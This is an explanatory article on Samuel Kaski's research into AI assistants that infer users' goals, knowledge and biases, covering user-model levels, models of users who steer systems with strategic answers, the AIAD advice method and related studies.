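# Samuel Kaski's Research on AI Assistants That Model Their Users

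## Why Kaski wants assistants to model their users

Samuel Kaski is a professor of machine learning who works at both Aalto University in Finland and the University of Manchester in England. His main field is probabilistic machine learning, which represents uncertainty as probabilities and updates them as data come in. Since the early 2010s, part of his research has been on AI assistants that build mathematical models of their users. Such a model covers what the user wants, what she knows and where her judgement tends to go wrong, and the assistant uses it to decide how to help.

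ELLIS's *Meet the Board* (2025) lists Kaski's posts as of November 2025. He is the founding director of ELLIS Institute Finland, part of a European network of AI laboratories, and sits on the network's board. He also heads the Manchester Centre for AI Fundamentals and, in his home country, the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). He did much of his work on assistants with colleagues at Aalto, including Tomi Peltola, Mustafa Mert Çelikok, Pedram Daee and Sebastiaan De Peuter.

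AI systems need a goal before they can help, but people often know their own goal only in part. Kaski illustrated this problem with drug design when he received a Turing AI fellowship from the British state, announced in the University of Manchester's *New Human-AI Research Teams could be the future of research* (2021). Existing tools can generate candidate molecules if given a precise objective function, a formula that scores every molecule, but chemists find that formula hard to write. Kaski said that with an imperfect specification, the system "will very cleverly produce results we do not want". For example, if the formula rewards a molecule for binding to its target but leaves out toxicity, the program may well return a molecule that binds well but is poisonous.

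At the start of a research project, part of the goal does not exist yet, so better phrasing would not remove the difficulty. In FCAI's *How modeling user intent could revolutionize what we can do with AI*, also from 2021, Kaski said that AI cannot help users who cannot formulate what they want. FCAI proposed an assistant that offers alternatives and shows what each would lead to, so that users work out their goals along the way. Chatbots have since made loosely worded requests routine, but a chemist who has not decided how much toxicity she would accept for a given gain in potency still has no definite goal to describe.

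Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees the problem similarly. He says in MIT's *Building machines better understand human goals* that the field is abandoning the "standard model", in which people give the machine a fixed, known objective. How to infer goals from behaviour then becomes a central research question.

### The concepts

A **user model** is the assistant's account of how a person's goals, knowledge and limits produce the behaviour it observes. FCAI's *Bridge program at AAAI focused on collaborative AI and modelling of humans* summarises a 2024 tutorial in which Kaski and De Peuter illustrated this with hotel bookings. With the simplest user model, an assistant treats a traveller's choice among three hotels as evidence of what she values. But a hotel can look better when it is listed beside one that is slightly worse and costs slightly more. An assistant whose user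 model includes this effect will draw a different conclusion from the same booking.

A **reward function** assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the user. For a commuter who cares only about getting home quickly, it might subtract one point for every minute of travel.

A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, describes choices made step by step. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that an action leads to each possible next state, and rewards. For example, suppose the commuter is at a bus stop. Walking home always takes 30 minutes. If she waits for the bus, she gets home in 15 minutes with probability 0.8 and in 45 minutes with probability 0.2, an average of 21 minutes. Under the reward function above, she should wait.

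**Inverse reinforcement learning** runs this calculation backwards, starting from behaviour and looking for the reward function that would explain it. Suppose an assistant sees the commuter walk home every day. If it assumes that she knows the odds and plans perfectly, it must conclude that she cares about something besides time, perhaps exercise. But she may believe that the bus is punctual only three days in ten. By her estimate, waiting then averages 36 minutes, so walking is the right choice even if she cares only about speed. The assistant should offer her a more pleasant route in the first case and a bus timetable in the second.

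To tell them apart, the assistant needs something like **theory of mind**, the human ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and predict what they will do. A friend who knows that the commuter moved here last week and has seen one bus fail to turn up immediately guesses why the commuter walks.

A **multi-armed bandit** repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from feedback which is best. Someone new to an office faces the same problem when she chooses between returning to a decent café for lunch and risking a bad meal to find out whether the place next door is better. In the interactive systems that Kaski's group studies, the program does the picking. In round t it suggests an item i(t), and the user responds with feedback a(t). Each item i has a value πᵢ to the user. The program doesn't know these values at the outset, but it tries to maximize the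 total value of its suggestions.

### Four levels of user model

*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts user models into four levels by how much planning the assistant attributes to the person giving feedback. Kaski co-authored this short position paper for a workshop on human-computer interaction. A film recommender and one of its viewers, Anna, can illustrate all four levels.

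At level 1, the designers fix the model of the user's behaviour in advance. They might assume that anyone who finishes a thriller wants another. Anna watches thrillers only when her brother visits, but the recommender offers them to her all year. Even simulations built on detailed theories of human cognition count as level 1 if nothing in them changes during use.

A level 2 recommender learns a profile of Anna from her ratings. Examples are bandits and collaborative filtering, which suggests films that people with similar ratings liked. Both have been very successful commercially, and both assume that Anna's rating, a(t), depends only on the film, i(t). Under this assumption, one star for a horror film means that she dislikes it.

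A level 3 user model represents Anna as having a plan but taking the system around her to be fixed. Suppose that on a Tuesday night she opens the comedy shelf, passes over two long films and starts one that lasts 85 minutes. A profile would record that she likes short comedies. A level 3 recommender can also account for the possibility that she may want to be in bed by eleven, and suggest the long films again on Saturday. Çelikok and colleagues place inverse reinforcement learning at this level. They also cite earlier work by Daee, Kaski and others on systems that question experts. An expert learns from what such a system shows her, so her answers combine what she already knew with what she has just learned. The user model in that work reverses this update to recover her original knowledge.

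At level 4, Anna knows that the recommender learns from her. She enjoyed the horror film but gives it one star, because her children share the account and a high rating would fill the home page with similar films. The level 2 recommender therefore misjudges her taste. A level 4 recommender has a model of Anna that includes her understanding of the recommender. It can use this to calculate what she would expect each rating to lead to, and look for a goal that makes one star the sensible choice. In the paper's notation, the feedback a(t) now depends on both the current item and the item she expects next.

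The scale ranks models by how much adaptation they attribute to the user, not by accuracy. If Anna taps the stars absent-mindedly, a level 4 recommender will wrongly treat her ratings as strategic, and a level 2 recommender would have served her better. Higher-level models are also harder to learn during use. For both reasons, the paper leaves the choice of level to the application. It says that most existing systems were at levels 1 and 2, and predicts that levels 3 and 4 will matter in the next generation.

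### The case for treating interaction as a multi-agent problem

After presenting the classification, Çelikok and colleagues propose that researchers formulate human-AI interaction in general as a problem with several agents, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. They argue that current practice treats users as sources of data and assumes that users treat the system as a tool, and that neither side understands the other. They think the solution is for each side to form a model of the other.

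Their argument starts from studies of human teams, which found that teams perform better when their members are good at reading other people's mental states, whether they work online or face to face. The paper then turns to the shortcomings of inverse reinforcement learning. The main one, illustrated by the bus stop example, is that behaviour does not determine a reward function unless the observer also knows how the person plans. In addition, a method designed for a single agent in a fixed environment does not account for a user and an assistant reacting to each other.

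Game theorists have studied agents that reason about one another since the 1960s, so the proposal can draw on existing mathematics. For example, cognitive hierarchy theory ranks players by how many steps of reasoning about others they carry out. The interactive partially observable Markov decision process extends the standard Markov decision process to agents that cannot see the full state of the world and that hold beliefs about other agents' models. The paper concedes that the computation these agents require is a large challenge.

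The argument is weakest where it moves from human teams to teams of people and programs. Inferring what others are thinking helps people work together, but this does not show that a computed substitute will help a program work with people. The paper presents that claim as a belief. Its own direct evidence is a word-guessing game in which ten participants did better with a system that assumed they had a plan.

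If the assistant interprets Anna's ratings based on how she thinks the recommender works, her idea of it has to be roughly right. A system that confuses its users will therefore also misread them. Predictability usually matters for users' comfort, but here it also affects whether the statistics work, which is why the paper calls on specialists in explainable AI and cognitive science to help.

### From a search engine to an ERC grant

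The agenda began with helping people search when they did not know what they were looking for. In the early 2010s Kaski took part in a project to build a search engine that modelled the user's intent during the search and suggested keywords to add to the query. His slides from a 2017 workshop, *Interactive intent modelling*, list the obstacles. People's information needs are underspecified, uncertain and change as they read. A system that learns their interests too quickly traps them in a bubble, so it must sometimes explore beyond what they seem to like. Users are also lazy about giving feedback. According to FCAI, Kaski's team realised that people need the same kind of support in solving problems far beyond search.

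Kaski gave the user a larger role in his May 2020 keynote slides, *Data analysis with humans*, which move from the user as a data source to the user as an active agent, and then as a decision maker. FCAI's *Designing AI that understands humans' goals better* (December 2019), which announced the word-guessing research, quoted him as saying that AI systems could so far understand users' goals "only in very simple situations", and that truly helpful assistants needed a lot more work.

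The 2021 fellowship, "Human-AI Research Teams – Steering AI in Experimental Design and Decision-Making", turned the idea into a programme for science and medicine. FCAI put Kaski's share of the funding at a little over €5 million for five years, with more than €10 million to come from the university and its partners. The University of Manchester named three areas of application: diagnosis and treatment, experiments in synthetic biology and drug design, and digital twins, which are virtual copies of physical systems such as a building or a city. In radiotherapy for lung cancer, for instance, doctors must weigh effect against side effects for a new patient by combining their own expertise with measurements from earlier patients. *Toward AI assistants that let designers design* (2023), published during the fellowship, states in its abstract that AI should "cooperate, not automate".

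In June 2025 Kaski won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), worth €2.5 million according to Tech.eu's *Finland’s new AI powerhouse* (2025). The five-year project, ODD-ML, addresses a different problem. A machine learning system works when new cases resemble its training data, but in research and development they often don't, because the purpose is to make something new. Collecting more data may cost too much or be impossible. In FCAI's *A revolution for R&D with the missing link of machine learning*, Kaski suggests that asking a human expert, while keeping her workload small, "may be a way around" the problem.

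Experts are hard to learn from because their knowledge is imperfect, much of it is tacit, and they have little time. The project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, therefore proposes modelling each expert to infer her inductive biases, the assumptions a person uses to generalise from a few cases. The system would use cognitive models based on computational rationality, the theory that seemingly irrational behaviour is the best a person can do given her cognitive limits and her own view of the task. It would do much of the computation beforehand so that it can respond while the expert waits.

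This changes the purpose of the user model, from inferring the user's goal in 2021 to chiefly inferring the expert's knowledge in 2025. The 2019 paper had criticised AI for treating people as sources of data. ODD-ML also uses people as a source, but it has to work out how they arrived at an answer before relying on it. Goals still matter, since FCAI describes theory of mind in this setting as an understanding of scientists' often tacit objectives. Kaski also thinks his group can build AI agents that reason about the behaviour of several experts at once, whose aims shift and who must reach some consensus. All of these are aims. Tech.eu presents systems that carry over from the laboratory to real research as the result, but Kaski says only that the work "may" lead to them.

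### What Kaski says about human involvement

In comments to FCAI accompanying the ERC grant, Kaski said he aims for a future in which "humans are involved one way or the other". He called automation with humans explicitly in the loop the most interesting scientific challenge. He added that the outputs must be useful and make sense to users, whether they are scientists or people with AI assistants on their phones.

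The phrase "one way or the other" allows for a good deal of automation. In another 2025 interview, Aalto University's *Keys to growth*, Kaski spoke of using AI to improve the research cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and of making that cycle "either automatic" or one that includes the human expert. He also said that nations should not see AI development as a competition, because he would rather choose the best partners from anywhere.

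In April 2026 he described his institute's plans in Aalto University's *ELLIS Institute Finland is launching machine learning fundamentals out of the lab*. The institute intends to build a nationwide foundation model for healthcare, trained on Finland's health registries. This single large model would have many uses, including real-time support for clinical decisions. Doctors and researchers would access it through what Kaski calls virtual laboratories, secure platforms that combine human expertise with simulations.

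## Users who steer the system through their answers

Anna gave one star to a horror film she had enjoyed in order to influence her later recommendations. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019), which Kaski co-authored, presents a mathematical model of users who do this and of a system that takes it into account.

The work was originally titled *Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems*, which refers to the nested models of level 4. Peltola presented it under that title in a talk at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. An earlier version of the paper, also with that title, focused more on human-computer interaction. The published version treats the user as a teacher and the system as her pupil.

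### Teaching a learner that picks its own questions

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training data that lead a learning algorithm to the right result with as little effort as possible. The teacher usually designs the data. To teach a program the boiling point of water, she could give it just two examples, liquid at 99°C and steam at 101°C.

A recommender or search tool chooses what to ask about, and the user can only respond. She can influence which items come up only through her answers, and sometimes a false answer is the most useful to her.

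False answers can help a program learn. Peltola and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that tries to draw a line between dots and crosses, always asking about the point whose label is most uncertain. Given true labels, it spends ten questions on unhelpful points and draws a poor line. A teacher who switches a few labels can steer it to more representative points, which improves the line. In a larger test, the classifier had to sort white wines by quality and could ask about wines from a pool of 2,000. With a teacher that planned ahead, it came close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on all 2,000 after about 20 labels. But this teacher was a program that had every label in the pool and could calculate how each answer would change the classifier, which no person could do. The advantage also depends on the number of questions being limited, since true answers can lead to a good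 classifier too but may take more questions.

### From an answer to a goal

In the main model, a multi-armed bandit suggests items and learns from yes-or-no answers. Suppose a user has the word "violin" in mind and the program asks whether "wood" is relevant. An honest answer might be "yes", but she answers "no" because she guesses that "yes" will bring up "timber" and "furniture", while "no" will send the program elsewhere, perhaps towards music.

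Her problem is a Markov decision process. The state is the history h of items and answers so far, and her action is the next answer, y. The transition probabilities are the program's chances of picking each item after that answer. The reward is how well the upcoming items match her goal, which the model represents as a set of numbers, θ. Q(h, y; θ) is the total reward she can expect if she gives answer y and continues as well as she can. If she looks only one question ahead, Q is the average relevance of the possible next items, weighted by the program's chance of picking each one.

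People don't always find the best answer, so the model makes better answers more probable without making them certain:

p(y | h, θ) = exp(βQ(h, y; θ)) / Σ exp(βQ(h, y′; θ)),

where the sum runs over both possible answers, y′. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the answer with the higher Q.

This is the **planning teacher** model. The system uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the user's goal from her answers. It calculates how probable those answers would have been under each possible goal, and shifts its belief towards the goals that make them likely. It can calculate this because the environment the user is planning in is the system's own learning rule, which it knows. The usual alternative is the **naive teacher** model, in which the probability of "yes" depends only on how relevant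 the current item is.

An example with two items and made-up numbers shows how much the choice of model matters. Say the system has asked about item 1. If the user answers "yes", it will ask about item 1 again, and if she answers "no", it will move to item 2. She looks one question ahead, so Q is θ₁ for "yes" and θ₂ for "no". The system considers it equally likely that θ₁ is 0.6 and θ₂ is 0.5, or the other way round.

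With β = 20, a planning user for whom item 1 is better by 0.1 says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If the two items' values were swapped, the probability would be 0.12. One "yes" therefore makes the system 88% confident that item 1 is better. Under the naive model, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, so a "yes" raises the system's confidence only to 55%. That small gain comes entirely from what the answer reveals about item 1. If the system already had item 1's value, a "yes" under the naive model would give it no information about item 2, whereas a planning user's "yes" amounts to a comparison between the two.

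A system that assumes users plan their answers can be misled by a user who simply answers honestly. Suppose item 2 is better. An honest user says "yes" to item 1 half the time, and whenever she does, the same arithmetic leads the system to assign 88% probability to the wrong order.

Peltola and colleagues guard against this with a mixture of the two models:

p(y) = α · p(y | planning) + (1 − α) · p(y | naive).

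The system starts with no information about the weight α and learns it along with the goal. If α were one half, a "yes" in the example would lead the system to assign a 71% probability to item 1 being better.

### Why the nesting stops

The user in this model assumes the system takes her answers at face value, but it actually allows for her steering. If she realised this, she would choose her answers differently, and the system would then need a model of a user who knows that it expects steering. Each could keep adjusting to the other in this way indefinitely.

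The model limits how many levels deep the user and the program reason about each other, mainly because deeper nesting requires too much computation. For a user who plans four questions ahead among 100 items, an exact calculation must follow 100⁴ paths, or 100 million, for each possible first answer. Peltola and colleagues avoid this by replacing the many possible next items with a single average item, weighted by how likely the program is to pick each one, which leaves eight paths. Another level of nesting would require a calculation like this at every step of a larger one. Deep nesting would probably describe few users anyway, since players in experimental games tend to reason about one another for only a step or two.

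### The simulations

Peltola and colleagues tested the model by simulating searches for a target word. They ran 100 replications, each with 100 words and 30 questions. The program represented each word by numbers derived from its use in news articles, so it could generalise from one word to related ones. The simulated users answered either naively or by planning, with β = 20.

When few words were relevant, users who planned their answers did slightly better than naive users, even with a system that took the answers literally. The improvement was much larger when the system used the planning model. When many words were relevant, honest answers were already informative, so planning helped less with a literal system, but it still helped considerably with one that used the planning model. Results were similar with wine and leaf data, and with 500 words instead of 100.

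A system that assumed users were planning did markedly worse with naive users than a literal system did. The mixture largely removed this risk, performing about as well with either kind of user as the model designed for that kind. The researchers also tried planning horizons of up to four questions and found a marked improvement at three. But when the simulated users planned carelessly, at β = 5, their poor steering made learning worse. In the two-item example, lowering β from 20 to 5 cuts the probability of the better answer from 0.88 to 0.62.

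These simulations gave the system a great advantage because the planning users followed the same formula that it used to interpret them, usually with the same β. Its user model also correctly represented how those users thought the system worked. The results therefore show what the method can gain when the user model is right, but not whether people behave this way.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer objected that without a joint game-theoretic model of teacher and learner, it was unclear why the combination worked. Another praised the finding that truthful answers can be suboptimal as the paper's most significant contribution. The meta-review recorded one significant reservation, that the reviewers wanted a better intuitive understanding of why and when false labels help.

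### The word-guessing study

The researchers then tried the method on ten university students and researchers. Each participant received a target word and helped a program find it among 20 words by answering yes or no to up to 15 questions of the form "Is this word relevant?" Çelikok and colleagues used this game as evidence in their position paper. Everyone played 20 rounds with the naive model and 20 with the mixture, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants received a cinema ticket and could earn another if the program found the word quickly enough.

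Participants did better with the mixture, and after 12 questions the difference was significant at p < 0.01. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the same people played for the same words with the same starting questions. But there were only ten participants, all from a university, and the researchers had told them to help the system find the word as fast as possible. Someone choosing a film at home may not be trying to help the system.

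It is also unclear why the mixture did better. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't convincingly attribute the gain to users having a useful mental model of the system. Another possible explanation is that "relevant" is vague. Participants may have said "yes" only to words very close to the target, without planning anything, and the mixture may happen to suit that habit better than the naive model does.

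Participants showed some sign of adapting their answers to steer the program. Before playing, they had rated how relevant every word was to every other. When the researchers generated answers from these ratings, the program did worse than it had with the same people answering live. It may also have done worse because turning a rating between 0 and 100 into a yes or no lost information.

### Whether people steer unprompted

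The case for modelling steering involves three claims: that people steer, that steering improves their results, and that results improve further when the system recognises it. The word game mainly tests the third. Colella, Daee and colleagues, including Kaski, tested the first two in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020), using a system that took every answer literally.

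In one study, 21 participants saw a curve on a screen and helped a program find its highest point. The program had no access to the curve. It chose a position along the horizontal axis, and the participant reported the height there by sliding a cursor. The program tended to choose positions where its estimate of the height was high or still very uncertain. An honest answer could therefore keep it near a lower peak, while an exaggerated answer could steer it towards the unexplored region that contained the highest peak.

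The on-screen question was only about the height of the line, but participants exaggerated or understated it. On a scale from 0 for a truthful answer to 100 for the largest distortion the screen allowed, their answers averaged 19.7. Colella and colleagues write that most answers were far from the true values. But the standard deviation was 26 and the distribution had a long upper tail, so a minority of large distortions probably accounts for much of the average. This measure would also count small cursor errors as steering.

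Steering helped. Participants scored significantly higher and improved faster than the baseline, which was the same program receiving true heights for the same curves. Two of the 21 participants did worse than the baseline. One reported not understanding the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what the program would do. Moderate steering appeared to work best. Participants who knew about this kind of optimisation did no better overall than the others, though they may have reached good scores in fewer steps.

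People steered the program without being told to give false answers, but the setup encouraged them to steer. They knew they were supposed to help, they could see their score, and a display showed the program's current estimate of the curve and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without that display, participants were much less able to steer. Eighteen of the 21 people in the main study also had a background in computer science, technology or engineering.

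*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) later provided better evidence that ordinary users steer recommendation systems. The researchers recruited 750 people online to use a music player and analysed data from 657. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups could differ only in what they believed about it. Participants told that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Participants also behaved differently when they expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like so that they don't get too much of the same.

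This is steering in a broader sense than Colella and colleagues measured, because people who press "like" more often on songs they do like aren't giving false answers. The experiment also can't show whether steering worked, since the songs were random. But it suggests that steering isn't limited to computer scientists.

### Whether it pays to recognise steering

It is harder to show that recognising steering helps further. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a closely related problem in which a robot infers a person's goal from her actions. A "literal" person just pursues the goal, while a "pedagogic" one acts to teach the goal to a robot that assumes she is literal. These correspond roughly to the naive and planning teachers.

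They proved that when the person and robot share the same payoff, the four pairings always rank in the same order from best to worst, apart from ties. The best is a teaching person with a robot that expects teaching, because that robot is by definition the best response to her. Next is a teaching person with a literal robot, because she has adapted her behaviour to it. A literal person with a literal robot ranks third. A literal person with a robot that expects teaching ranks last, because the best response to a literal person is a literal robot.

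Peltola and colleagues' simulations produced the same ranking. The proof supplies some of the theory their reviewers found lacking, but it also makes the simulation results less surprising, because recognising the user's steering can't hurt when the system's model of her is exactly right. The simulations add an estimate of how large the gain might be.

Milli and Dragan compared the robots using data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid whose coloured tiles were either safe or costly. Some participants knew that a learner would watch their moves and try to work out which colours were safe. Even with these participants, the robot designed to interpret moves as teaching was slightly less accurate than the literal robot at inferring which colours were safe, although the difference was not significant. It used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with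 settings chosen to match the participants' behaviour.

Milli and Dragan explain this result by noting that people differ in how much they teach, and that this variation reduces a robot's performance more if it is built to expect teaching. They tried estimating how much each person taught, which resembles learning the weight α in the mixture, but this made no difference. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their goals, since it may predict most moves correctly but misinterpret the few that distinguish one goal from another.

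The two studies used different tasks, and the word game did show a gain with real users, but it had only ten participants, which is little evidence to weigh against this failure. There is now good evidence that people steer, and Colella and colleagues give reasonable evidence that it helps when users can see what the system is doing. Whether a system should try to recognise steering depends on how well its designers can describe the way people steer. When they can't, taking users' answers literally is safer.

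### Why the system must be predictable

A system that looks for steering will misread users who can't predict the effects of their answers. The pilot by Colella and colleagues suggests that people quickly lose the ability to steer when they can't see the program's state. For the word game, the researchers replaced a selection rule that involves chance with a more regular one to reduce variation between question sequences. This change should also have made the program easier to predict.

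Cen and colleagues point out that behaviour recorded under one algorithm may not represent how the same people would behave under another. If a music service stops counting likes and starts counting listening time, users who notice will change how they listen, even though their taste is the same. A system that models steering therefore needs to account for how its users thought it worked when they gave each answer. *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, a poster by Katt and Kaski that proposes a preliminary framework for such models, defines a user by her objective and her belief about the AI.

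## Assistants that infer goals and biases and give advice

Unlike participants in the word-guessing game, someone designing a building or a drug often starts without a definite target. De Peuter, Antti Oulasvirta and Kaski start from this difference in *Toward AI assistants that let designers design*. Their running example is planning a day trip in an unfamiliar city. A traveller may not know how many museums she can stand, or whether one more would be fine after some shopping, until she puts a trip together and looks at it.

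Most design software needs the user's goal first, and finding it by asking can take hundreds of questions. The three researchers propose an assistant that recommends changes while the user keeps working. When she is planning a trip, each recommendation shows the resulting trip with its cost and length, and she can accept it or make a change of her own. The assistant learns about her goal from her choice, and she can correct its mistakes at once. Online shops learn people's tastes from large numbers of customers, but few design tasks have that many users. For example, engineers build too few pedestrian suspension bridges to train a recommender on them.

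### One round of advice

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, turn this idea into a method called AI-advised decision-making (AIAD). "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has never seen the user solve the problem. It knows which actions are possible and what they lead to. In the day trip, each action adds or removes one sight. The assistant doesn't know the user's reward function, which depends on numbers ω, or her bias parameters, θ.

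In each round, the assistant recommends an action, observes what the user does, updates its beliefs about ω and θ, and plans its next recommendation. To interpret her choice, it needs a user model. AIAD's model assumes that she first picks an action a by herself, with better actions being more likely, as in the planning teacher's formula. She then compares a with the recommended action, a′, and switches with probability

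p(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂[Q(a′) − Q(a)])).

Q(a) is again the total reward she expects from action a and whatever follows. If both actions look equally good to her, she switches half the time. The number β₂ measures how reliably she picks the one she thinks is better, as β did for the planning teacher. In design problems she can also decide to do nothing. The model calculates Q from her view of the problem, which may be incomplete or wrong, so Q reflects her biases.

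For the day trip, the assistant keeps a list of 1,024 hypothetical users, each with her own tastes and biases, and gives more weight to those whose predicted behaviour matches what it has observed. It then plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Each simulation draws one hypothetical user from the list, predicts her responses and scores the result by her reward function. A recommendation can score well because it improves the trip, or because the user's response will help the assistant give better advice later. De Peuter and Kaski used 750,000 simulations to plan a recommendation, and an average run of the day trip took about ten hours of processor time.

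AIAD covers only part of the original case for cooperation. It assumes that ω stays the same, so the user has a complete goal from the start but can't describe it. The model doesn't fit a traveller who realises halfway through that she doesn't want to visit any more museums.

### Why the traveller rejected the museum

Suppose the assistant recommends a museum two kilometres from the rest of the trip, and the traveller rejects it. She may dislike museums, or she may have an anchoring bias, which makes people resist large changes to what they already have. De Peuter and Kaski model this bias as a refusal to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from the current route.

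In an example with made-up numbers, the assistant starts by considering four kinds of traveller equally likely. It recommends a distant museum, which a traveller who likes museums and is willing to go far would accept with probability 0.9, and the other three kinds with probability 0.1. When the traveller rejects it, the assistant multiplies the probability of each kind by the chance that this kind would reject the museum, then rescales the results to add up to one. The traveller accepts the next recommendation, a museum close to the route, which both kinds of museum lover would accept with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1.

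| Kind of traveller | At first | After rejecting the distant museum | After accepting the nearby one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes museums, will go far | 25% | 4% | 8% |
| Likes museums, stays close | 25% | 32% | 75% |
| Dislikes museums, will go far | 25% | 32% | 8% |
| Dislikes museums, stays close | 25% | 32% | 8% |

The first rejection is equally consistent with her disliking museums and with her refusing to go far. Her response to the nearby museum distinguishes the two explanations, and the assistant is now 83% sure that she likes museums. Without the bias in its user model, the assistant would have been 90% sure after the first rejection that she dislikes museums, and might never have recommended the nearby one.

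If she had rejected the nearby museum too, the assistant would assign a 94% probability to her disliking museums, but it would have learned almost nothing about her attitude to distance. A distant park would then be a better test of that.

### Tests with simulated users

In the day trip test, simulated users chose among 100 sights for a trip of up to 12 hours. They differed in their interests and in how much they would pay for admission, and roughly half had the anchoring bias. De Peuter and Kaski ran the test 75 times and compared AIAD with users working alone and with three methods that automate the task. The first method learned the user's goal by inverse reinforcement learning and then planned the trip. The second asked the user to compare pairs of trips first. The third automated by default but could return control to the user at any step.

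AIAD produced significantly better trips than all the baselines from 18 interactions onward. It started slowly because it began with an empty trip and the user had to make every change. A second version, which could also change the trip directly, was ahead of all the baselines from eight interactions onward.

To test whether inferring the bias mattered, the researchers also tried one assistant that assumed nobody had it and another that assumed everybody did. Both did significantly worse than standard AIAD after 11 interactions. Before that, the bias made little difference, because there were still interesting sights close by.

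In the second test, users managed stocks of three products with uncertain demand. Unsold goods cost money to store, and running out drove customers away. Each user planned with a single estimate of demand, which could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs of 50 steps each.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 |
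| AIAD | 185.5 |
| AIAD, assuming optimism | 179.9 |
| AIAD, assuming no bias | 175.5 |
| AIAD with automation | 175.0 |
| AIAD, assuming pessimism | 173.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then automation (best result) | 165.6 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| User alone | 123.7 |

AIAD performed almost as well as a system that knew the user's reward function from the start. Advice that assumed no bias raised the reward by about 52 points over the user working alone, and inferring the bias added ten more, a significant improvement.

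Automation helped when the user could spend little effort, since the assistant's changes required none from her. In the day trip, it could also add distant sights that a biased user wouldn't have accepted. When none of the users were biased, automation had no significant advantage. In the inventory test, the version with automation was ahead from 19 user interactions onward, but standard AIAD overtook it when the user took part in all 50 steps.

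In principle, the option to automate can't lower the score, because the assistant could always give advice instead. But its search was only four steps deep and relied on imperfect beliefs, so it probably overrated some of its own decisions. A user can ignore a bad recommendation to bake 12 loaves, but if the assistant bakes them itself, the loaves go into storage and the assistant misses a chance to learn from her choice.

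All the users were simulated, and they followed the same user model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that a perfect model of a person is unlikely, and that they tested the effects of errors in the reward function but not in the user model. In *Toward AI assistants that let designers design*, 200 further simulations of the day trip also showed faster progress with an assistant, but the assistant's hypotheses again included the simulated designers.

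### Whether goals and biases can be told apart

The museum example works because it allows only a few explanations, which the assistant can test. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that without such limits, an observer can't infer a person's goal from her behaviour, even if the observer can predict everything she will do.

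A person can be described by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns R into behaviour. Reversing the sign of R and also reversing how the planner responds to reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. A traveller who loves museums and plans well therefore acts like one who hates them and always picks what she will enjoy least. A third explanation is that she has no preferences and just behaves this way. Watching her in more cities wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

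Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, and they argue that the explanation without preferences is probably even simpler, because a realistic account of human biases needs a lot of detail.

AIAD avoids this problem by restricting the user model. The model assumes that users are more likely to take actions that look better to them, which rules out a traveller who seeks misery, and it allows only a few specific biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions "normative assumptions" and consider them necessary, because observation alone can't supply them. AIAD is therefore consistent with their proof, but it depends on choosing the right restrictions. For example, its day trip model has no parameter for a mistaken belief that museums close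 on Mondays, so a traveller who holds that belief will seem to dislike museums. According to the AIAD paper, an assistant can infer goals and biases only "up to limitations on identifiability".

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied assistants for simulated users who were still learning which option was best. Assistance helped most of these users, but an assistant that did not model their learning could leave them worse off than no assistance.

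### When the best action is bad advice

An assistant that knows the user's goal can still do harm by recommending the best action. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a two-choice task. Going left at the first choice ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where left loses 1 point and right gains 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the first choice, and would guess if she reached the second.

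The best plan is to go right twice, so the assistant recommends that. Suppose the user follows each recommendation with probability α. With probability 1 − α she goes left and gets 0.5. Otherwise she reaches the second choice, where her average reward is α, because she follows the advice with that probability and guesses the rest of the time. Her expected reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²,

which exceeds 0.5 only if α is above one half. At α = 0.25 it is 0.44, so the assistant has led her into a situation that she can't handle without advice she usually ignores.

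Dieckow and Murena proved that if an assistant knows how the user behaves and how often she accepts advice, and plans accordingly, it never leaves her worse off than she would be alone. In the example, it would recommend going left whenever α is below one half. AIAD also plans around the user's predicted response, so it should avoid the same problem if its user model is right. In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, the most damaging error was greatly overestimating how often the user accepts advice. Their tests used a simple grid world and no human participants.

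Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add another reason for rejecting good advice, which is that the user can't easily judge it. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite of her code because checking it would take all day. In their user model, the probability of acceptance is a logistic function of

κ[ΔV − ρg(d)],

where ΔV is the improvement, d is the size of the change, and g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to evaluate. The number ρ measures how strongly this difficulty puts the user off, and κ how decisively she responds.

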